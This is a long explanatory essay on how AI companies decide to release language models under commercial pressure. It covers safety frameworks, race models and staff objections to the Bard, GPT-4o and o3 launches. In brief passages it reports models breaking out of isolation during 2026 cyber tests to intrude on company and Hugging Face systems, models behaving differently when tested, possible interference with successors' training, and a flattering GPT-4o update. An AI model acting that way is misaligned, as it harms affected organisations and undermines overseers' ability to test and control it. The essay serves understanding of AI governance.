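# Commercial pressure to release language models and the safety judgements of the researchers who build them

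## Who decides that a language model is ready for release?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text and code and increasingly carries out whole tasks on a computer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build some of the most capable ones. Both companies earn money by releasing models to customers or the public, either as products or through a programming interface that other firms' software can call. Rivals, customers, revenue targets and investors all create pressure to release models earlier. Some of the people who build and test the models have objected that models were released before the safety work was done.

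Researchers train and evaluate a language model and advise on its release, but at OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether to release it. How much weight a researcher's objection to a release deserves depends on what information the researcher had access to and exactly what they objected to.

### From training to release

A language model is first pre-trained to predict text. Its builders, the researchers and engineers who design and train it, then turn this "base model" into something usable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how builders fine-tune the base model on examples of ideal responses and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct,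 helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The builders choose the signals and their weights, so they know best what went into the model. They find it harder to predict how the model will behave, because they often test many small adjustments one at a time and then combine them, and the combination can behave in ways that none of the separate tests showed.

The next step is pre-release evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI routinely scores models on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation, and treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced model designers also spend time talking with the new model to see whether anything feels wrong, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety staff, who test models for dangers, reduce those dangers or review releases, need tests that can stop a launch. In 2025, the OpenAI tests that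 could do so dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do direct harm. The company used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident invention of facts) more to track progress, though it promised that year to let such faults block a launch too.

A good result on these tests is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later draw out more. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes.

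Red-teamers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully in order to find its faults, though they cannot prove that they have found them all. Employees and outsiders both do this work, and software now does some of it. Anthropic runs a "bug bounty" that pays anyone who finds a worrying jailbreak (a way of getting past the model's safeguards), and hundreds of people have taken part. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method at least as good as all those participants together at finding holes in its weapons filters.

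Outside testers see what the company agrees to show them, which varies widely. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI, worked with Anthropic on very different terms within a few weeks in autumn 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions. For another project, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). METR could publish its top-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

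OpenAI's framework leaves outside input optional: the company "may" seek it. In practice it has gone further, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside groups, METR among them, would examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. (Alignment means how far a model behaves as its developers intend.)

Once the model has passed its safety checks, OpenAI tests it with real customers for the first time. It gives the model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use with those for the old version. The test measures averages over a short time and can miss harm that users enjoy, as it did in April 2025 with an update that flattered them.

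At OpenAI, the decision to release a model draws on a Capabilities Report, which covers whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers how well the protections work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Leadership overrides a reviewer or tester when it releases a model against their advice.

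Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, specialists draft a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, are told of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, most recently with version 3.4 in July 2026.

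The public sees this process through the system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models covers biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, cyberattacks, alignment and ordinary harmlessness. Anthropic also used it to report unfavourable news, raising its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". But the company chooses the tests and writes up the results, and an outsider often cannot tell what result would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November card: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good, but still wants to know which number would have led to a different one.

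### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a company says it will require stronger safeguards. Companies publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, along with the tests and safeguards that a model needs before training, use or release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's framework matched levels of capability to levels of protection, and the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the protection in place in time. Other companies wrote their own frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that they share, among other things, schedules for testing, conditions for halting development and some form of oversight. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary, although GovAI notes that such documents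 have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Take biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic draws one threshold at a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and to use it. Crossing it triggers a package that the company calls ASL-3 protections:

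- classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges
- exemptions from those filters for trusted users only
- continual red-teaming and bug bounties
- security controls, partly against theft of the model itself

Anthropic judged that its September 2026 model had crossed this threshold but not the next one, which concerns novel weapons. It held that view "with some uncertainty" and released the model to the public with the filters on.

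So a company can sell a model that is over a danger threshold and still comply fully with the framework. Crossing the threshold changes the conditions of release but does not forbid it, so a researcher who says that a model is over the threshold has not yet said that the company should withhold it.

### Who is meant by "the researchers"

News reports often use one word, such as "researchers", for everyone at an AI company, so a headline saying that a company's researchers think its new model is unsafe could refer to the people who built the model or to the safety staff who tested it. The builders know how the model was made and probably use it every day, so their unease may reflect a problem that no formal test covers, but they may not have seen the results on bioweapons or cyberattacks. The safety staff ran the tests for those dangers, and they know which tests the model failed and which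 they had no time to run before release. They are usually the first people to ask about a claim that a specific model poses a specific danger.

Many employees belong to neither group. They sell the product, run the data centres or write policy. They may be right that the company is in a hurry, but that is weak evidence about the model. The gap between these employees and the two groups is narrower at Anthropic than one might guess, because Anthropic shares the final, unredacted risk reports with its regular-clearance staff and lets employees report breaches of the policy anonymously.

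Outside testers' careers don't depend on the launch the way employees' careers do, but testers are limited to the access they negotiated. When an outside tester says "we found no serious risk", that finding covers only what the tester could examine. Executives receive summaries of everyone's findings, along with revenue forecasts and news about rivals. Outsiders cannot tell whether an executive who overrides a safety team read the same evidence and accepted more risk, or gave the evidence less attention than the people who produced it.

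### Four different complaints

People also mean different things by "unsafe". At least four separate judgements travel under the word:

1. This model is dangerous.
2. Nobody has tested this model enough to know.
3. The company's safeguards are too weak.
4. The whole field is moving too fast.

OpenAI first said that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, but it did not yet know. Within weeks, after more testing, it announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model did meet that level. It said that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Not knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold can be reason enough for precautions. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out the possibility,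 even with no direct evidence that they had crossed it.

A single reviewer can also reach both a reassuring and a worrying conclusion about the same models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Quoting only one of these findings could make METR seem more or less concerned than it was.

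The difference between a dangerous model and weak safeguards is clearest when a company sells one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) introduced a model that the company said people could misuse to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. The public got Fable 5, which hands questions on some risky topics to a less capable model. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", so it set the filters to err on the side of blocking and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A researcher could consistently consider Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public and Fable 5 acceptable. Another could object to releasing either one to the public because they expect somebody to get past the filters.

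Someone who complains about the pace of development may not object to any particular model, and may even support the next release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "pacing the frontier", meaning joint action by companies and governments so that safety work keeps up with capabilities. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Companies still sometimes act alone. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, a reason that concerns both safeguards and speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must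 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing to hold it back at signs of trouble, or a rule requires them to.

Different complaints call for different remedies. Another month of testing would satisfy someone who says nobody knows enough about the model. It would do very little for someone who thinks the filters are poor, and nothing for someone who wants the whole industry to slow down.

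### Decisions that come before release

Companies now use their strongest models internally, sometimes for months, before releasing them to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, gives the details. During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the internet and relies on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm. A safety review precedes each move to the next stage. Before employees may use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding sessions to see how it tends to behave. Then, before any customer can use it, the model gets access to the internet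 and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI itself describes as a large change in risk.

Models can also cause harm before anyone decides whether to release them. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A more cautious release decision would therefore not have prevented the break-ins.

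In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that for several kinds of misaligned behaviour, its own use of its models is more likely to lead to catastrophe than customers' use. It also describes a separate review before internal deployment. One reason for concern about internal use, given in its scaling policy, is that a model employees rely on heavily could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence the company uses to judge whether those successors are safe. Outsiders may learn about such a model late, because the April version of the policy gives Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model after determining that the model poses significant new risks.

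The rules have also started to apply earlier, during development. In OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September 2026 and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

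## Why would a company release a model its own researchers think unsafe?

An executive can agree with a researcher that a model is risky and release it anyway, because waiting has a cost too. The usual explanation goes like this:

1. The first company to release a more capable model gains customers, revenue and investment that slower companies struggle to win back.
2. Safety work takes time, so a company that does more of it releases later.
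3. If the model does harm, the company that released it bears only part of the cost.
4. Rivals will not wait.
5. So each company releases earlier than all of them would choose if they decided together.

A company can release a model its own researchers think unsafe without anyone being reckless. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then working at OpenAI, describe a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Every company would be better off if all of them took more care, but each expects to lose by doing so alone. This argument shows only that companies will release models sooner than they would have agreed to together. It would hold even if each company tested for five months when together they would have chosen six, and in that case the public might lose very little.

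Critics dispute every step of this argument. They question the first premise, that being first is profitable, because a follower can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clear. Askell and colleagues cite business research in which late movers often do better, and they present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They add that AI development may have no end point, in which case companies compete to stay ahead, and one with a comfortable lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

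The second premise, that safety work delays release, looks weaker if a company can test a model while it finishes the rest of the product. But the premise only requires that the same money and staff would have produced a faster release if the company had spent them elsewhere. Safety can also cost sales without costing time, as when Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 block harmless requests. (How much risk an extra month of testing removes is a separate question.)

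Lawyers and economists mostly dispute the third premise, because courts, regulators and customers can make a company pay for harm. In his "race to the top" argument, Amodei disputes the fourth, that rivals will not wait, by claiming that companies copy each other's good practices as well as their haste. Anthropic takes the fourth premise seriously enough to require its board's approval for decisions that rely heavily on what rivals are doing anyway.

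Someone can also accept all four premises and deny that the result is bad. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but their customers benefit from lower prices. Competition over safety differs from a price war only if early release harms people more than it helps them, and defenders of early release dispute that it does.

Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, which they do not believe but adopt as a worst case. They warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, since people who expect a company to chase profit at all costs may help make it do so. Their argument also leaves out non-commercial forces, such as researchers who object to a release.

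### A small model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the argument, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each precaution a team takes lowers its chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

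A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, so a team gains little by cutting corners when *µ* is high.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at complete safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067, and winning is worth 1 to it. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by 0.01, an expected loss of 0.005. Each team therefore has a reason to cut safety. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. At *s* = 0.75, the gain and loss from a further 0.01 cut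 are both 0.005, and neither team can do better by changing its safety alone (a "Nash equilibrium").

Each team still wins half the time, as it did with complete safety, but there is now a 25% chance of disaster, so each team's expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.375.

With five teams, each would have won only one race in five, so the same cut costs it 0.002 instead of 0.005, while the gain in its chance of winning is unchanged. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster, still with *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1:

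| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes things worse. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk when it is weak: with two teams, one with a capability of 0.4 sets its safety at only 0.2. When everyone's capability is public, the leader also has to consider how close the runner-up is. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and sets its safety at 0.5, the runner-up can win by dropping its own to just under 0.3. If the leader lowers its safety to 0.2, the runner-up would have to abandon every precaution just to draw level, which would gain it nothing. So at *e* = 1, the leader can set its safety no higher than its lead without risking being overtaken.

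Both results have exceptions. If skill matters far more (*µ* = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a five-team race is rarely weak. Halving enmity (*e*) in the two-team race also cuts the risks in the table from 25%, 50% and 52% to zero, 33% and 30%.

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for AI companies, so the percentages are only illustrations. An enmity (*e*) of 1 also overstates most commercial rivalry, since the company that releases second still has customers and can try again with its next model.

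This model of the race includes only the competing teams, and a team that causes a disaster loses everything it hoped to win, yet teams still cut safety. The race can therefore produce too little safety even when a careless winner ruins itself. The third premise, that a company escapes part of the harm, makes the problem worse.

### What people did in an experimental race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that teams calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how people behaved. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Each player acted as a company racing one other player for "technological supremacy".

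In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each; if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

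Only players who won or tied risked a "setback", which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Even when the maximum risk was 90%, taking a little risk was tempting. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, a player who chose Unsafe once would beat a rival who always chose Safe. The player would win the whole prize instead of half, at a 10% risk of losing everything, but the rival could make the same choice.

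Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later, and it is hard to compare with the others because 67 of its 97 players were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group.

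The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about level, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In a separate analysis that allowed for some pairs being more inclined to take risks than others, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

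The experiment gives weaker support to the title's claim that falling behind pushes people to take risks, though the claim may well be true. After a round in which both had played Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe. This effect was only just significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) and was not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

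The players are an imperfect stand-in for companies. They could earn at most £5 in bonuses from a session of about 20 minutes. They had no safety staff to overrule, no regulator and no reputation to lose, and their risks could hurt only themselves. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. Two Unsafe players earned more per round than two Safe ones, so some may have chosen Unsafe simply for the money. The experiment makes it more plausible that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it cannot measure how strong any such effect is between Anthropic and OpenAI.

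### The pressure in 2026

The companies have very large sums at stake. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion, its revenue over a full year would be $68 billion. The company therefore has to keep growing or raising money to cover the next year's commitments and its other costs.

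Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter makes its finances look worse than they are. It lost $104 billion over the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. The loss from running the business in the first half was only $693 million, according to a report in The Register that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*. But the company returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of text and other data that the models process. Revenue can therefore fall quickly if they move their work to a rival's better model.

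In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). People who buy at that price are counting on growth, but they have little formal power over releases because the seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the shareholder vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the board. Within two weeks of the listing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

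OpenAI is under greater financial pressure. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures that Stan (2026) cites in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Its third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but the company still lost more than it took in. Стаценко (2026), in *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд*, gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, while Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the operating loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI has put off any stock listing until 2027 and is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10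 billion* (2026).

Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. The Journal's sources largely blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target.

This supports part of the first premise. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's strong third quarter to new models, along with lower prices and a focus on agents, so a good release does seem to bring in money fast. But customers did not spend more after GPT-6.2 came out, so an early release is not worth much if the model disappoints people. These figures show how expensive it would be to fall behind, which weighs against a safety researcher's request for another month. They do not show that an executive cut a particular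 safety test short.

### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

Drug makers also profit from reaching the market sooner, yet they do not compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that drug makers face consequences for their failures. Regulators set requirements, injured patients sue, and a company that sells a harmful product loses customers and its reputation. Drug makers still race, but these pressures raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. If this explanation is right, a society can weaken the third premise, that the company bears only part of the harm.

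Even without a regulator, markets give companies some incentive to make their products safe, provided that customers can tell safe products from unsafe ones and the company expects to keep dealing with them. Askell and colleagues doubt that this works as well for AI. Customers can't inspect a language model for hidden dangers any more than passengers can inspect aviation software, and the company may not know the dangers either. Customers can wait to see what goes wrong after release, but this is a poor way to learn about irreversible harms.

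Many of the people an AI system could hurt are not its customers. If a car's brakes fail, the driver may be injured, and so may a pedestrian who had no say in which car the driver bought. Similarly, someone who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers harms patients who may never have heard of the company that made the model.

A company's liability is also limited, because it cannot pay out more than it has. Anthropic's share filing warned investors that the company's models could create "existential risks" to society, according to The Register's description in Tsai's post. No court could make a company pay for harm on that scale, so a company that considers only its own losses will give too little weight to harms larger than it could pay for.

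When Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, governments had made few rules specifically for AI. Laws that build on the companies' safety frameworks have since raised the minimum legal standard, but it is still much lower than the one for medicines. In the United States and Europe, a drug maker generally needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new drug, whereas executives at OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether to release a model.

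### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's founders had their own answer to the fourth premise, that rivals will not wait. Amodei argues that a company can compete in a way that makes its rivals more careful. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented researchers, which pushes other companies to adopt similar practices. Published risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry. Amodei stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

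Amodei's main evidence comes from recruiting. Many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Amodei writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates had cited it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

The mechanism is believable, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence for it is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence. Amodei does not name the practices or the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Recruits can also reward only what they can see, and they would notice a published safety framework more easily than an extra three weeks of testing before a launch. According to the argument in premises,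 companies will cut that extra testing.

There is some public evidence that other companies copied Anthropic's safety practices. Several wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI later let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Anthropic had. Competition for staff may have encouraged this, but a White House accord had also called for embedding evaluators, so it is hard to know how much influence Anthropic's example had.

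Amodei concedes that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that Anthropic's strategy involves a tension, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads but also speeds up the field by leading. To stay in front, Anthropic has to keep releasing models good enough to win customers, which puts its rivals under the same pressure it hopes to relieve.

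## What did staff object to in the releases of 2023 to 2025?

Employees of Google and OpenAI have described several releases from 2023 to 2025 as rushed or unready. The best known are Google's chatbot Bard and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI has itself documented another case, an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and admits it was wrong to release it. Financial pressure gives a company a reason to hurry, but only people who saw a release up close can say whether it did. Most of the criticism of Bard, GPT-4o and o3 comes from employees and testers who spoke to journalists anonymously, so it is hard to check how much each of them had seen.

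### Google's Bard, March 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no public rival, although it had done much of the underlying research and had built a chatbot model called LaMDA. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, draws on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Employees told Bloomberg that Google had held back because it was wary of the technology's power and of the ethics of putting it into search. In December, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and became willing to take more risk. According to the employees, the leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

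That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group that checks products against the company's AI principles. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. A product still needed 100% in areas such as child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Bloomberg does not report that anyone relaxed a standard for physical danger. Still, the reviewers knew three months before Bard came out that the company wanted to release products faster.

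Google then asked employees to try Bard. One asked it how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have led to a crash. Another asked about scuba diving and got answers that "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Bloomberg does not say how many agreed or what their jobs were.

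Simple factual errors make a chatbot a poor product, but deadly diving advice endangers anyone who trusts it. A beginner could easily ask a chatbot how fast to surface from a dive, although few people will ever need its help to land a plane. The employees found real faults by asking Bard ordinary questions, which required no special training in safety.

The most formal objection came in March, when reviewers on Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the expanded analysis to senior managers from product, research and business. They chose to go ahead with "a limited experimental launch" that had disclaimers and stronger guardrails.

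In both versions, the reviewers said Bard was not ready and Google released it anyway, so the launch overrode them no matter who ordered it. It matters more what the senior leaders read. Gennai mentions a list of risks in her statement, but does not say whether the leaders also saw the reviewers' conclusion. An executive who sees only a list of risks, each with a planned remedy, can approve the launch without feeling that they have overruled anybody, which is harder to do after reading that the reviewers judged the product not ready.

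Google opened Bard to the public that month and called it an experiment. The company told Bloomberg that responsible AI was still a top priority and that it was continuing to invest in the teams working on it. Google's responsible AI team had lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including the head of governance and programs.

Some employees disagreed with the objectors, believing that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others wanted the public to have new technology as soon as possible, because feedback would improve it faster. Bloomberg does not say how common either view was, and 18 people who agreed to talk to reporters are not a representative sample of Google's staff.

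Bloomberg's article came out in April, about a month after the launch, and reports no one being hurt by following Bard's advice. That is only mildly reassuring, since a month is short and a diver who got into trouble might never have told Google why. In the article, ethics staff said it had become futile to speak up, and two employees said that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. Google did require them for research papers, some cloud business and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children's features. Several employees also saw new rules for internal discussion groups as policing speech. If they were right, later Google releases may have drawn fewer recorded objections without being any safer.

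### GPT-4o, May 2024

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It then set up a "preparedness" team to test for catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, was the company's first big chance to use the team's testing rules. The Washington Post investigated how the testing went, in a report that the Sun Journal republished.

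The Post's account relies mainly on three people familiar with the launch, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They said OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and some of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited staff to a party to celebrate the product before the testing had begun. Testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

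The party is weak evidence, even though it has become the most famous detail of the launch, because companies book rooms in advance and can cancel a party. OpenAI's commitment to the date would matter if it was so firm that a bad test result could no longer change the company's plans.

A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, described a plan for that situation. The representative had foreseen that time would be tight and had raised it in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI could therefore have held back the newer version after a bad result without moving the launch date or the party.

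The fallback would have helped only if the team could find a serious problem within the week and somebody had time to understand it. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time for its analysis. Much of the preparation, however, came before the week for testing the model itself. The team had begun practice runs a few weeks before the launch date and had lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model was ready.

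The representative said the week was enough for the tests but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". Afterwards, the team's reaction was "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said OpenAI had met its White House commitments by running extensive internal and external tests and by holding back some multimedia features for further safety work. The company committed to allowing more time in future.

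The critics and the person defending the tests agreed that the work was rushed into one week and that this was a bad way to work. They disagreed about whether the week was long enough, and the critics did not point to any test that the team had skipped or any danger that it had missed. OpenAI's claim to have kept its promise is also hard to assess, because the promise was voluntary. Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Post that outsiders have no meaningful assurance that companies faithfully follow their own policies.

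The employees expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new testing rules as an afterthought. Models are tested because expectations formed beforehand are sometimes wrong, which weakens the argument an executive could make for spending less time on a model that everyone expects to be safe. A team that has only ever tested in a rush is also badly prepared for a model whose results are in doubt.

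No catastrophe of the kind the team was testing for followed the launch. The harms people later blamed on GPT-4o came from its private conversations with users, some of whom were suicidal or delusional. Another month of testing for bioweapon and cyberattack risks would probably not have revealed those harms.

### o3, April 2025

o3 is a "reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It can also browse the web and run code as it works. On 11 April 2025, five days before its release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. OpenAI had previously allowed months, as Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety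 testing as it races to innovate* (2025) noted.

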